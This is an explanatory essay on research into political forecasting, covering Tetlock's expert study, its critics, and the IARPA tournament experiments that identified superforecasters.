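Specialists were not significantly better at forecasting their own region than experts from other fields. Some knowledge clearly helped, since the undergraduates did far worse than the experts, but the benefit levelled off well before someone became a specialist.

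The chimpanzee comparison has circulated in several versions. Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, report that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than rules that predicted more of the same. In a harsher New Yorker review, which *The Limits of Expertise* quotes, Louis Menand wrote that on the first of Tetlock's two scales the experts did worse than if they had assigned each outcome a 33% probability, and concluded that they were poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys. Daniel Kahneman repeated the comparison in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes.

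Menand's first scale was calibration, on which the chimpanzee is very hard to beat if each of the three answers comes true about a third of the time. The Brier score also counts discrimination, and by that score the experts' most confident forecasts still beat the chimpanzee's. If "sure thing" means 100%, those forecasts score 0.27 on the 0–1 scale, where lower is better, and the chimpanzee's 33% scores 0.35 for the same events. If "little or no chance" means 0%, the experts score 0.15 and the chimpanzee 0.16. Gardner and Tetlock's version is therefore more accurate.

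The image of darts is also misleading. No animals took part, and the rule gives every answer an equal probability instead of betting on the one a dart hits. With three equally likely answers, treating the dart's pick as certain would average 1.33 on the 0–2 scale, twice as bad as the 0.67 for giving each answer a third. The finding concerns the average expert on difficult questions, often about events years away. It does not imply that every expert was guessing or that members of the public would have done as well.

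### Hedgehogs and foxes

Some experts did better than others, and Tetlock traced the difference to how they thought. It mattered little whether they were on the left or the right, or optimists or pessimists about the world.

Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line of ancient Greek poetry: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain events through a single theory and extend it to new cases. A hedgehog economist, for example, might expect every government intervention to fail. Foxes combine ideas from several traditions, distrust grand theories and accept that their explanations may conflict. Tetlock used a questionnaire about thinking style to place the experts on a scale between the two. It included questions about how much they disliked ambiguity, how willing they were to consider opposing views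 and which of Berlin's animals they resembled. Most experts fell between the extremes.

Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Gardner and Tetlock report that the chimpanzee would have beaten the hedgehogs rather soundly. The foxes beat the chimpanzee, though not by a wide margin, and lost to the statistical models.

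Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs, and worst of all on long-range questions there. Political extremism also made a large difference among hedgehogs and little among foxes. Tetlock's explanation is that hedgehogs who know more have more material for building a persuasive story around their favourite theory, so they become more confident without becoming more accurate. Steve LeCompte adds in a review of the book that hedgehogs predicted change too often. This hurts accuracy on questions where the status quo is one of three possible answers and often the most likely.

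The experts who appeared most in the news media were also especially poor forecasters. Tetlock pointed out that editors and producers want guests who defend one clear position tenaciously, which hedgehogs do well. The study only observed the experts, so it cannot show that thinking like a fox makes a forecaster more accurate. Foxes may have differed from hedgehogs in other ways that the questionnaire did not measure. The study also does not show that hedgehogs are useless, since someone who pushes a single theory hard can produce ideas that a fox would then weigh against others.

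### How experts explained their failures

Tetlock also went back to experts after the outcomes were known and asked what they now thought. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he tracked how they reacted when events seemed to confirm or refute their forecasts. Those who had been wrong rarely concluded that their theory was wrong. They had several other explanations:

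- The conditions of the forecast were never met. An expert who predicted that a reform would revive an economy could say that the government had not really carried it out.
- An outside shock intervened, such as a war or a sudden death, that no theory of politics could be expected to cover.
- "I was almost right." Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991 and argue that it nearly succeeded.
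- "I was just off on timing." The event had not happened yet, but it would.
- Politics is too unpredictable for a single outcome to prove anything.
- "I made the right mistake." Overestimating a threat was wiser than underestimating it.
- Something improbable simply happened, as improbable things sometimes do.

As Tetlock was writing, supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq were using some of these defences. They had predicted that the troops would find weapons of mass destruction. Some said the weapons would still turn up, and others said it had been prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein's arsenal.

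Any of these defences may be true in a particular case, and the last is logically correct, since an event given a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. But experts used them selectively. Those whose forecasts came true seldom said they had almost been wrong, although some of those forecasts must have only narrowly come true.

Tetlock tested this more formally by asking experts to state in advance how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if the main rival view was correct. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can then be used to calculate how much their confidence should change once the outcome is known.

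Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her own view and 20% in the rival one. She thinks a government has a 20% chance of surviving if she is right and a 60% chance if her rivals are. If the government survives, she should multiply her odds of four to one by 0.2/0.6, giving four to three, so her confidence should fall from 80% to 57%. According to Jason Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by a result moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, a typical fox would drop to about 67% and a typical hedgehog to about 76%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after an outcome that counted against them.

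Many experts later recalled giving a higher probability to what had happened than they actually had, which made learning from their forecasts even harder. Foxes were less prone to this error. The result is a good reason to write forecasts down.

### Adjusting the scores for the experts' excuses

Tetlock devoted a chapter, "The Hedgehogs Strike Back", to the ways hedgehogs could argue that the scoring was unfair to them. He recalculated the scores with several adjustments, each accounting for one of these objections.

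The first adjustment allowed for experts' values. If missing a war is worse than raising a false alarm, a forecaster may reasonably lean towards predicting war, so Tetlock reduced the penalty for the kind of mistake the expert considered less serious. The second changed the weight of errors at different points on the probability scale, because the step from 0% to 10% may matter more than the step from 40% to 50%. The third allowed for differences in difficulty, since some experts worked on volatile countries where base rates were little help. The fourth dealt with disputes over what had happened.

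The most generous adjustment gave partial credit for forecasts that had nearly come true or might still do so. For example, an expert might have given a 90% chance that Quebec would vote for independence from Canada in the October 1995 referendum, which voters rejected by 50.6% to 49.4%. Ordinary scoring treats the outcome as 0, so the penalty is 0.81 on a 0–1 scale. If the scorer accepts that independence "almost" won and treats the outcome as 0.3, the penalty falls to 0.36, but the penalty for a rival who said 10% rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Someone therefore has to decide how much credit to give one side for a near miss, knowing that it will increase the other side's penalty.

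Most of these adjustments narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes without closing it. Only very liberal credit for near misses came close to removing it, and under scoring that liberal, hardly any forecast would count as wrong. The adjustments are useful mainly because they express forecasters' excuses as numbers that other people can dispute. Anyone who thinks the hedgehogs deserve more credit can say how much, but then has to give every forecaster the same credit.

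### The critics

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it made experts look worse than they are. In *Tackling Tetlock* he pointed to a rule in the methodological appendix that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Tetlock needed busy people to keep answering, so he left out questions whose answers seemed obvious to them, but experts agree on those questions and are usually right. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Caplan called the questions Tetlock did ask too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Offering three sensible categories also made random guessing more accurate. Random guesses would have been hopeless if the task had been to predict next year's inflation rate to the nearest percentage point.

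Caplan is right about the comparison with chance. Any expert would assign a probability of roughly 0% to France and Germany being at war next year, while an equal-odds rule would assign 50%. A hundred such questions would put the experts far ahead. How experts compare with chance therefore depends on the mix of questions, and there is no correct mix. His objection is weaker against the other comparisons. "No change" is also the right answer to most easy questions, so adding them would help the extrapolation rules at least as much as the experts, and it would not obviously help hedgehogs more than foxes.

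His other complaint was that Tetlock did too little to stop demagogues from using the book to attack expertise itself. In the study's one major comparison with laypeople, the Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than both the experts and the chimpanzee. Gardner and Tetlock later also warned that cynics were citing the results to justify "populist know-nothingism" and ignoring the difference between foxes and hedgehogs.

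John Cochrane, another economist, defended the hedgehogs on different grounds. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that no one can do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock collected, and that hedgehogs excel at conditional ones, such as how much GDP will change if the government adopts a big stimulus. Policymakers need conditional forecasts, but these are much harder to score. If the government doesn't adopt the stimulus, there is no outcome to check. If it does, growth also depends on everything else that happens that year, and the expert can use any of the defences above. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the book or a 2010 symposium in the journal *Critical Review* had already covered each of Cochrane's defences. The study still offers little direct evidence on whether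 hedgehogs are better at conditional forecasts.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita thought that Tetlock had tested the wrong people. He distinguished "experts", who know the history, culture and language of a place, from "scientists", who know statistics, mathematics and systematic research methods. He claimed that formal models, including his own, had beaten expert judgement in hundreds of published forecasts. This fits Tetlock's finding that statistical models did best, but it doesn't show that the experts forecast any better than Tetlock found. A modeller's own list of successes is also weaker evidence than a test in which someone else chooses the questions.

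In the *Critical Review* debate, critics also disagreed about what the findings meant for government. One argued that experts share a core of fairly reliable knowledge, which political actors overlook because they seize on the experts' most extreme views. Another argued that if experts cannot predict whether GDP growth will fall within a broad range, they are unlikely to succeed at the harder task of predicting a policy's effects. Tetlock's data cannot settle this disagreement, because he asked about events on which experts disagreed and did not try to measure how well they understand the effects of policies.

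### Whether anyone could do better

*Expert Political Judgment* describes how well experts forecast when left to themselves. They worked alone and anonymously, and because many questions took years to resolve, they had few chances to learn from their results. Tetlock tried one common remedy, asking experts to imagine in detail the different ways events might unfold, but it backfired. Each scenario seemed more likely once the experts had pictured it, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Foxes were more susceptible to this effect than hedgehogs because they found it easier to take many scenarios seriously.

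Tetlock did not test whether training in probability, prompt feedback, teamwork or public competition would make forecasters more accurate. He chose participants for their professions rather than their forecasting ability. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the later tournament data suggested it was possible to spot and cultivate talent in ways he had not discovered in his previous work.

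## The US intelligence tournament of 2011–2015: rules and results

Tetlock's experts had forecast alone, with little feedback and nothing to gain from being right. IARPA paid for a tournament to test how much better people could do under good conditions. The tournament grew out of two opposite failures by US intelligence agencies. They did not put together the clues they had before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then read too much into their clues before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reporting weapons of mass destruction that did not exist.

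After each failure, critics demanded that it never happen again, which pushed analysts towards the opposite mistake. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) called this "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. Mellers and the political scientist Michael Horowitz describe the effect in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Analysts just accused of missing a threat are more likely to call the next ambiguous report a signal, and those accused of imagining one are more likely to call it noise, but neither change helps them tell the two apart.

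Tetlock and Mellers wanted both political parties to agree on measures of accuracy, so that neither could dismiss an estimate as politicised. But many people in the agencies resisted measurement and preferred critical reviews of analyses, according to *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010). Experts in other complex fields, however, had often drawn the wrong lessons when they relied only on such reviews.

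In June 2010 IARPA invited research teams to apply for funding under its *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010). A contingent estimate is the agencies' term for a conditional forecast, and an aggregative one combines many people's judgements. IARPA reasoned that many events that matter to national security leave too little data for a statistical model, so forecasting them requires human judgement. Research, including *Expert Political Judgment*, suggested that single experts and committees of experts forecast less accurately than a mathematical combination of many independent judgements. Two such combinations, the plain average of everyone's forecasts and the prediction market, had proved hard to beat. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a contract paying a dollar implies a probability of about 60%.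 IARPA wanted methods that would clearly beat both the average and the market.

Five teams, mostly based at universities, entered in 2011. They all received the same questions. Each team recruited its own forecasters and decided how to question them and combine their answers. IARPA scored only the combined forecasts. It asked the teams to find people comparable to intelligence analysts, whose education ranged from bachelor's degrees to doctorates, and did not allow the teams to pay forecasters for accuracy.

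### One question from wording to score

IARPA planned about 100 questions a year. Each team could nominate 50, but the programme manager decided which ones to ask, so no team could choose questions that suited its methods. The questions included whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011, how low the price of Brent crude oil would fall that winter and how many Syrian refugees the UN would count in April 2012. Most had yes-or-no answers. Others had three to five possible answers or were conditional on some other event happening first.

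The Berlusconi question shows how a question was turned into a score. Its writers listed resignation and defeat, then added "or otherwise vacate office" to cover any other way a prime minister could leave.

Small differences in a question's wording could change the answer. Mary Pat Campbell, an actuary who joined the Good Judgment Project for its fourth season, describes in Forecasting & Futurism (2015) how she lost points on a question about whether a financial indicator would cross a threshold at any time before the deadline. The indicator jumped across on some news and then fell back. She would have been right if the question had been about its usual level. Forecasters could ask for clarification while a question was open and could object afterwards to how the organisers had settled it.

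A forecaster's latest probability stood until she replaced it, which she could do as often as she liked (in Campbell's season, once a day), and the organisers scored it every day. Suppose the Berlusconi question had been open for forty days when he resigned, and that she had become more confident in two steps:

| Days | Her standing forecast | Score for each day (0–2 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 40% | 0.72 |
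| 21–35 | 70% | 0.18 |
| 36–40 | 95% | 0.005 |

Her score for the question is the average of her daily scores over the forty days, 0.43. Someone who said 70% on the first day and never updated the forecast would have received a better score, 0.18, even though her final forecast was much better. Daily scoring rewards forecasters for being right early, which made sense for agencies that wanted warnings.

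Averaging the daily scores also weakens the incentive to be honest, as Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb point out in their evidence review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The Brier score is proper for a single forecast, but its daily average is not proper when a question closes as soon as the event happens. If the event happens early, the average covers only a few days, so each counts heavily. If it never happens, the same forecasts count for less because the average includes all the later days.

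Suppose an event can happen only tomorrow, with a probability of 20%. If it doesn't happen, the question stays open for one more day and closes as "no". Today's forecast, q, then makes up the whole score if the event happens and half of it if it doesn't. On the 0–1 scale, where lower is better, it adds 0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8 × q²/2 to the expected score. This is lowest at q = 33%, so the forecaster does best by overstating the chance. Leech and Yagudin think this could have affected the project's forecasters, whom it ranked by their daily averages, but not people who traded on prediction markets, where a different rule applied.

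To keep forecasters from gaining by picking easy questions, the project's researchers then measured how far each person's score was above or below the scores of others who answered the same question. Lower scores are better, so 0.43 is good on a question where the others averaged 0.60, but 0.10 is poor where they averaged 0.05.

Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 at the end of the first year and $250 at the end of the second, regardless of accuracy. People who returned for the second year got another $100. Accuracy earned forecasters status through leaderboards, which displayed the best 10% of scores in each experimental group. Forecasters could see their own score beside them.

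The first year began with 2,246 volunteers. Mellers and colleagues required volunteers to have a bachelor's degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. Those who qualified were 36 on average, and 83% were men and about three-quarters were US citizens. They were well above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so news reports that called them average people were wrong.

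### The targets and the margins of victory

IARPA's benchmark was the plain average of forecasts from a separate control group, which the government's evaluators were to recruit. The teams had to improve on the benchmark's score by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. If the benchmark scored 0.40, a 50% improvement meant a score of 0.20. Funding for each further year depended on results, and IARPA warned that it would not keep teams that offered "only minor enhancements".

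The Good Judgment Project passed the final target almost at once. It led the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to a passage from Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*. *Forecasting Tournaments* reports that in the second year, the averaged forecasts of the superforecasters alone beat IARPA's targets for the fourth year. Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, gave a more cautious figure in *HFC Proposers’ Day* (2016), his slides for a later competition. He put the lead at more than 50% and called it the largest improvement in judgemental forecasting in the literature.

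Goldstein also gave the programme's Brier score as about 0.15. He said this was equivalent to assigning 72% to events that happened and 28% to events that didn't, a conversion that is correct on the 0–2 scale.

The size of the lead depends partly on who was in the control group, and accounts of this differ. A newspaper column reprinted in Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* reports that the agency hired a consulting firm to run a control group, which fits the original plan. *Forecasting Tournaments* describes the control group as forecasters randomly assigned to work alone without training. Only a lead over a separately recruited group would include any advantage from attracting better volunteers. The 60% lead could be over either kind of group, so it is a poor guide to how much the same methods would improve a given group's forecasts.

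The Good Judgment Project's lead over the rival teams is harder to explain away, because they had the same questions, deadlines and freedom to recruit. *Superforecasting* puts the lead at 30% to 70%, and *Forecasting Tournaments* at 40%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, give 35% to 72%, depending on the team. All these figures come from the winning side, but they agree fairly well, and luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large over 199 questions.

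The project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of days. Kokotajlo cites an average of 75% for individual forecasters and 47% for chance. The first two percentages are high partly because they count every day a question was open, including the last few, when the answer was often obvious.

After two years IARPA dropped the other teams, which included groups from the University of Michigan and MIT. *Superforecasting* explains that the Good Judgment Project was by then too far ahead. The company's own history, copied on the Longterm Wiki, gives the same reason, which is consistent with the terms IARPA had announced in 2010. The teams therefore competed only from 2011 to 2013. Mellers and colleagues later wrote that the project had won all four yearly tournaments, with more than 500 questions and over a million forecasts, but it was the only research team left in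 the last two.

The competition compared whole packages of methods, so the victory by itself doesn't show which methods produced it. The team's own breakdown in *Forecasting Tournaments* credits about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teamwork and markets. It credits the most, 35%, to the statistical method the project used to combine the forecasts after they were made.

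### Volunteers against analysts with classified information

The best-known claim about the tournament is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. It goes back to David Ignatius's column in *The Washington Post* on 1 November 2013. Citing a project participant, he wrote that the top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts", although the analysts could read intercepts and other secret data. National Public Radio repeated the claim in April 2014. Tetlock gave a similar figure, 25–30%, in a seminar that Kokotajlo cites, but he was comparing the project's combined forecasts with a prediction market inside the intelligence community.

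IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened this market in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. Analysts traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people had made some 190,000 forecasts on it by the time its funding ran out in 2020.

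The claim rests on a study that Goldstein and colleagues circulated in 2015 but did not publish in a journal. They compared forecasts from the analysts' market and the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that both had answered between the autumn of 2013 and the early summer of 2014. The scores were apparently on the 0–2 scale. The project's best method averaged 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the market's 0.23.

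Ignatius cannot have relied on the full set of these results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen figures from the previous year, but they do not know. Christian Ruhl, who has written about forecasting for government, says in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review that someone leaked the programme's results to Ignatius.

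The study also didn't test superforecasters separately. The method that scored 0.15 combined forecasts from the project's ordinary forecasters and its superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, expertise and test results, and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. A later article by Mellers, Tetlock and others nevertheless cited the study as showing that superforecasters had beaten analysts by roughly 30%, and Good Judgment Inc made a similar claim on its website. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler have since corrected the company's wording, and state that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

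Goldstein and colleagues chose the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, which flatters the winner a little, although several others came within 2% of it. The choice between kinds of method mattered far more. Leech and Yagudin report three comparisons from the same study:

- The project's best weighted combination was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.
- The project's own prediction market, where volunteers traded as the analysts did, was about as accurate as the analysts' market.
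- The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market.

Leech and Yagudin conclude that much of the 34.7% gap probably came from the way the project combined its forecasts. If the agencies had asked their analysts for probabilities and combined them in the same way, the gap might have been small. Tim Oliver, a critic in the comments, replied that nobody has separated this cause from others. For example, the project paid its volunteers, and the analysts may have trusted secret information too much because it was secret. Oliver is right that the study cannot settle the matter, but the two markets used similar methods and scored about the same, so the method of combination is the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

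In the tournament's fourth year, the superforecasters had their own prediction market. The company's chief data scientist found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and the method that had beaten the analysts the year before. This is indirect evidence that superforecasters trading among themselves might also have beaten the analysts' market. The evidence is weak because the two comparisons used different questions in different years, and failing to find a significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good.

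Even the draw between the markets is striking, since the volunteers used public sources. But we can learn little from it about specialists. According to Ruhl, analysts chose what to trade on, and an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the rouble as a break from work. He adds that prediction markets work poorly on classified networks because too few people can take part. The analysts' market may therefore have understated what the analysts knew.

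It is also unclear how the market compared with the agencies' written reports. Reports seldom contain numbers, so Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked five analysts who had not worked on them to estimate the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate than these estimates. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputed the conclusion. The five readers had first given their own forecasts on the same questions, and Leech and Yagudin cite his finding that the accuracy of those forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the probabilities they took from the reports. The least accurate reader's estimates from the reports had about two and a half times the error of the most accurate reader's, so the study may have measured the readers' forecasting skill as much as the reports' accuracy.

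The agencies made little use of either source of forecasts. One official told Samotin and colleagues that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market in its ten years. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the 25 officials interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like the project's in a finished report. When asked what would help such projects survive, 60% of the officials mentioned bureaucratic politics and 56% mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Almost half said that many colleagues did not know how accurate the forecasts were.

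### What the questions left out

The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Many of the daily scores therefore come from the last weeks before an answer, when forecasting is easier. In the second year, volunteers who worked alone and without training averaged 0.46 on the 0–2 scale in a question's first week, hardly better than the 0.50 they would have scored by always saying 50%. By the last week they averaged 0.26. The superforecasters already averaged 0.25 in the first week, so they had foresight that the others lacked. According to *Superforecasting*, as Kokotajlo quotes it, they were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. The tournament offers no evidence about forecasts five or ten years ahead.

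Every question also needed an answer that the organisers could check. This ruled out most of what policymakers ask about causes, intentions and the effects of their own decisions. IARPA had hoped for progress on conditional forecasts, and the teams did answer some conditional questions. John Cochrane considered such forecasts the hedgehogs' strength.

By the fourth season, the project was trying to address such issues more directly. It grouped narrow questions around broad ones. Scotland's independence referendum was part of a set on European integration, and the release of an American journalist from prison was part of a set on Iran. Someone still had to judge what the answers implied for the larger issue. The organisers also tried vaguer questions, which Campbell found so frustrating that she decided to avoid them.

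IARPA gave the forecasters their questions, so they did not have to work out what to ask. In the summer of 2001, only someone who already suspected an attack with hijacked airliners would have asked about one.

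## Training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters: the experiments

To find out which of its methods worked, the Good Judgment Project ran experiments inside the tournament. It assigned volunteers at random to different kinds of training and different ways of working. If volunteers had chosen for themselves, those who signed up for a course or a team may have been keener than those who didn't, which could have skewed the comparison. Mellers and colleagues published the results for the first two years in 2014.

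### Random assignment to training and teams

Of the 2,246 people who started the first year, 653 traded on prediction markets, which the project analysed separately. The other 1,593 formed nine groups of about 177 people, one for each combination of three kinds of training and three ways of working.

Some forecasters received no training. Others took a course in scenarios, where they learned to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and check that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. The rest took a course in probability, where they learned to look for reference classes, average estimates from polls, models and experts, extend existing trends and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes, and forecasters could go back to it during the year.

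Some people worked alone, and others worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. The rest joined teams of up to 25 people, who shared news, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. Team members also learned how to run an effective team, so the experiment measured the combined effect of teamwork and this extra instruction.

In the first year, team members were more accurate than people who could only see the crowd's forecasts, who were more accurate than people working alone. Psychologists had some reason to expect teams to do worse, because members may copy each other, leave the work to others or talk mostly about what they all already know. Probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training, which was better than no training.

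Seeing the crowd's forecasts helped mainly people who had been trained in probability. In the last week of a question, trained people averaged 0.29 on the 0–2 scale if they worked alone, 0.23 if they saw the crowd's forecasts and 0.19 if they worked in teams. Untrained people averaged 0.31, 0.30 and 0.22 under the same conditions.

In the second year, the project dropped the scenario course and the crowd's forecasts as separate conditions, limited teams to 15 people, and created elite teams of superforecasters. The table shows that year's average Brier scores (0–2 scale, lower is better) by the stage at which people made their forecasts, for questions open for at least a month.

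| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped more than training, especially near the end of a question, when there was more news to share. In the last week, untrained team members had almost 40% less error than untrained people working alone. Training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.02 to 0.04. In teams, it helped only in the middle weeks, and in the first week untrained teams did slightly better than trained ones. The comparison may slightly understate the value of training because some of the "untrained" people had taken the scenario course the year before.

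Both methods improved discrimination as well as calibration, but most forecasters remained overconfident, especially when they claimed certainty. Answers they rated 100% likely were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating. The average forecaster made only 1.5 forecasts per question in the first year, so many of the early 100% forecasts stayed unchanged until the question closed.

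The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the team effect because they count each forecaster as independent evidence, when people who discuss a question together tend to be right or wrong together. The roughly 500 team members in the first year belonged to perhaps two dozen teams, and the number of teams matters more here than the number of people. Mellers and colleagues report that teams beat people working alone in all four years, which is better evidence than any single test.

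It is harder to establish why teams did better, because the researchers did not control how team members worked together. Members who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2, but good forecasters may have had more to say. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analysed the teams' conversations and found that the more cooperative teams did better, as did those that reasoned explicitly about probabilities. All these scores measure the accuracy of individual members. Teamwork that improves each member's forecast can also make the members' errors more alike, so that averaging their forecasts removes less error.

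### Four years of training

The project kept revising its probability course and testing it on new volunteers. By the third year the course taught ten rules under the mnemonic CHAMPS KNOW. The six in CHAMPS covered probability and working habits, such as starting from comparable cases, using statistical models and reviewing past forecasts. The four in KNOW, which were about politics, were to consider the powerful actors, the norms and institutions that constrain them, other people's perspectives, and surprises that could upset the forecast. The course still took no more than an hour.

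Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10% better than those of untrained forecasters in the first year, 12% better in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The effect was smaller in the last two years, but the third-year comparison involved only 97 trained and 116 untrained people, and chance could explain the drop.

These figures cover only people who answered more than 30 questions, and that restriction can bias a randomised experiment. In the first year, 119 people with probability training and 152 without it passed the threshold. If the course made less committed people answer fewer questions, the trained people who remained would look better partly because they were keener. But in the second year the groups were nearly equal, at 205 and 194, and the effect was larger, so this bias cannot be the main explanation for the effect.

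Taking part in an earlier season did not significantly improve forecasters' scores. Those who forecast more often on each question tended to be more accurate, and in the first year part of the benefit of training seemed to come from this extra effort. The link was weaker or absent in later years. Training may also have made people's forecasts less erratic without giving them better information.

The researchers never tested the ten rules one at a time. In the fourth year, they asked trained forecasters to tick the rules they had used when explaining each forecast, then compared the scores of the forecasts behind more than 6,000 explanations. Using comparable cases was the most clearly associated with accuracy, while the political rules did not help. Forecasts explained by a review of past mistakes were less accurate than average, but this is weak evidence that such reviews are harmful, because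 people usually conduct them after getting something wrong.

### Testing luck against skill

At the end of the first year, the project chose the five best forecasters from each of twelve experimental groups, including the prediction markets. It put these 60 people into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Untrained people working alone got as many places as trained team members, so the selection did not simply reward good working conditions.

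It also means that "the top 2%" is only approximate. Sixty people are 2.7% of the 2,246 who started, and someone who came sixth in a strong group might have had a better score than someone who came fifth in a weak one. The 2% cut-off is also arbitrary. Forecasting ability varies continuously, and a cut-off at 1% or 5% would have produced a different set of superforecasters.

Any group chosen for its high scores contains people who were lucky. If thousands of people guess coin tosses, the best 2% will have an impressive record, but they will do no better than anyone else on the next series. This return towards the average is called regression to the mean, and the larger it is, the more of the original success was luck.

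Suppose each person's yearly score is the sum of a stable part, which is skill, and an accidental part that is independent from year to year. The correlation between two years' scores is then the share of the variation that comes from skill:

correlation = variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of luck).

The best prediction of how far someone's score will be from the mean next year is this year's distance multiplied by the correlation between the two years' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book, gives the correlation as 0.65. The superforecasters should therefore have fallen to about 0.65 × 2.4 = 1.6 standard deviations better than the mean, which is still very good but no longer exceptional.

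Mellers and colleagues found no evidence of regression to the mean in the second year, when superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), superforecasters avoided the expected decline two years in a row.

Kokotajlo also reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. This is consistent with the absence of regression, even though 30% dropped out. If keeping that status meant placing in the top 2%, a correlation of 0.65 predicts that only about 27% would have kept it. If the whole group had instead done 0.8 standard deviations better than the correlation predicts, its average would have stayed at 2.4 and about 68% would have remained in the top 2%. The others would have dropped out through bad luck.

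Luck alone cannot explain these results, because by chance only about one superforecaster in fifty would have stayed in the top 2%. Skill that people already had in the first year does not fully explain them either. On these figures, something else added about 0.8 standard deviations to the superforecasters' scores in the second year.

The size of that addition depends on the correlation, and 0.65 may be too low for people as committed as the superforecasters. As Kokotajlo notes, the tournament relied on volunteers, and some presumably lost interest or had less time in the second year, which would weaken the correlation for the whole field. Another way to estimate the role of luck is to measure how consistently people did across questions. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), put this consistency at 0.88 for the two years' 199 questions. By the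 standard formula for shorter tests, that is about 0.76 for the first year's 85 questions. At that level, the superforecasters should have fallen only to about 1.8, leaving 0.6 standard deviations to explain.

### Selection, elite teams and effort

The most obvious explanation is that the project changed the superforecasters' circumstances when it selected them. They joined teams made up only of excellent forecasters, received a flattering title and had a reputation to defend. Mellers and colleagues compare the effect of the elite teams to a "steroid injection".

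The superforecasters worked much harder than other forecasters. In the second year they made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions on average, against 61. According to a summary of the research by the Association for Psychological Science, they were also more likely than members of other groups to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions.

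The experiment cannot separate these influences because all 60 went into elite teams. The project could have measured the effect of elite teams by randomly assigning half of the 120 best forecasters to them and leaving the rest where they were. It could also have measured the effect of the title by telling only some of them that they were superforecasters. But the project was trying to win a tournament, so it had little reason to keep half of its best forecasters out of the elite teams.

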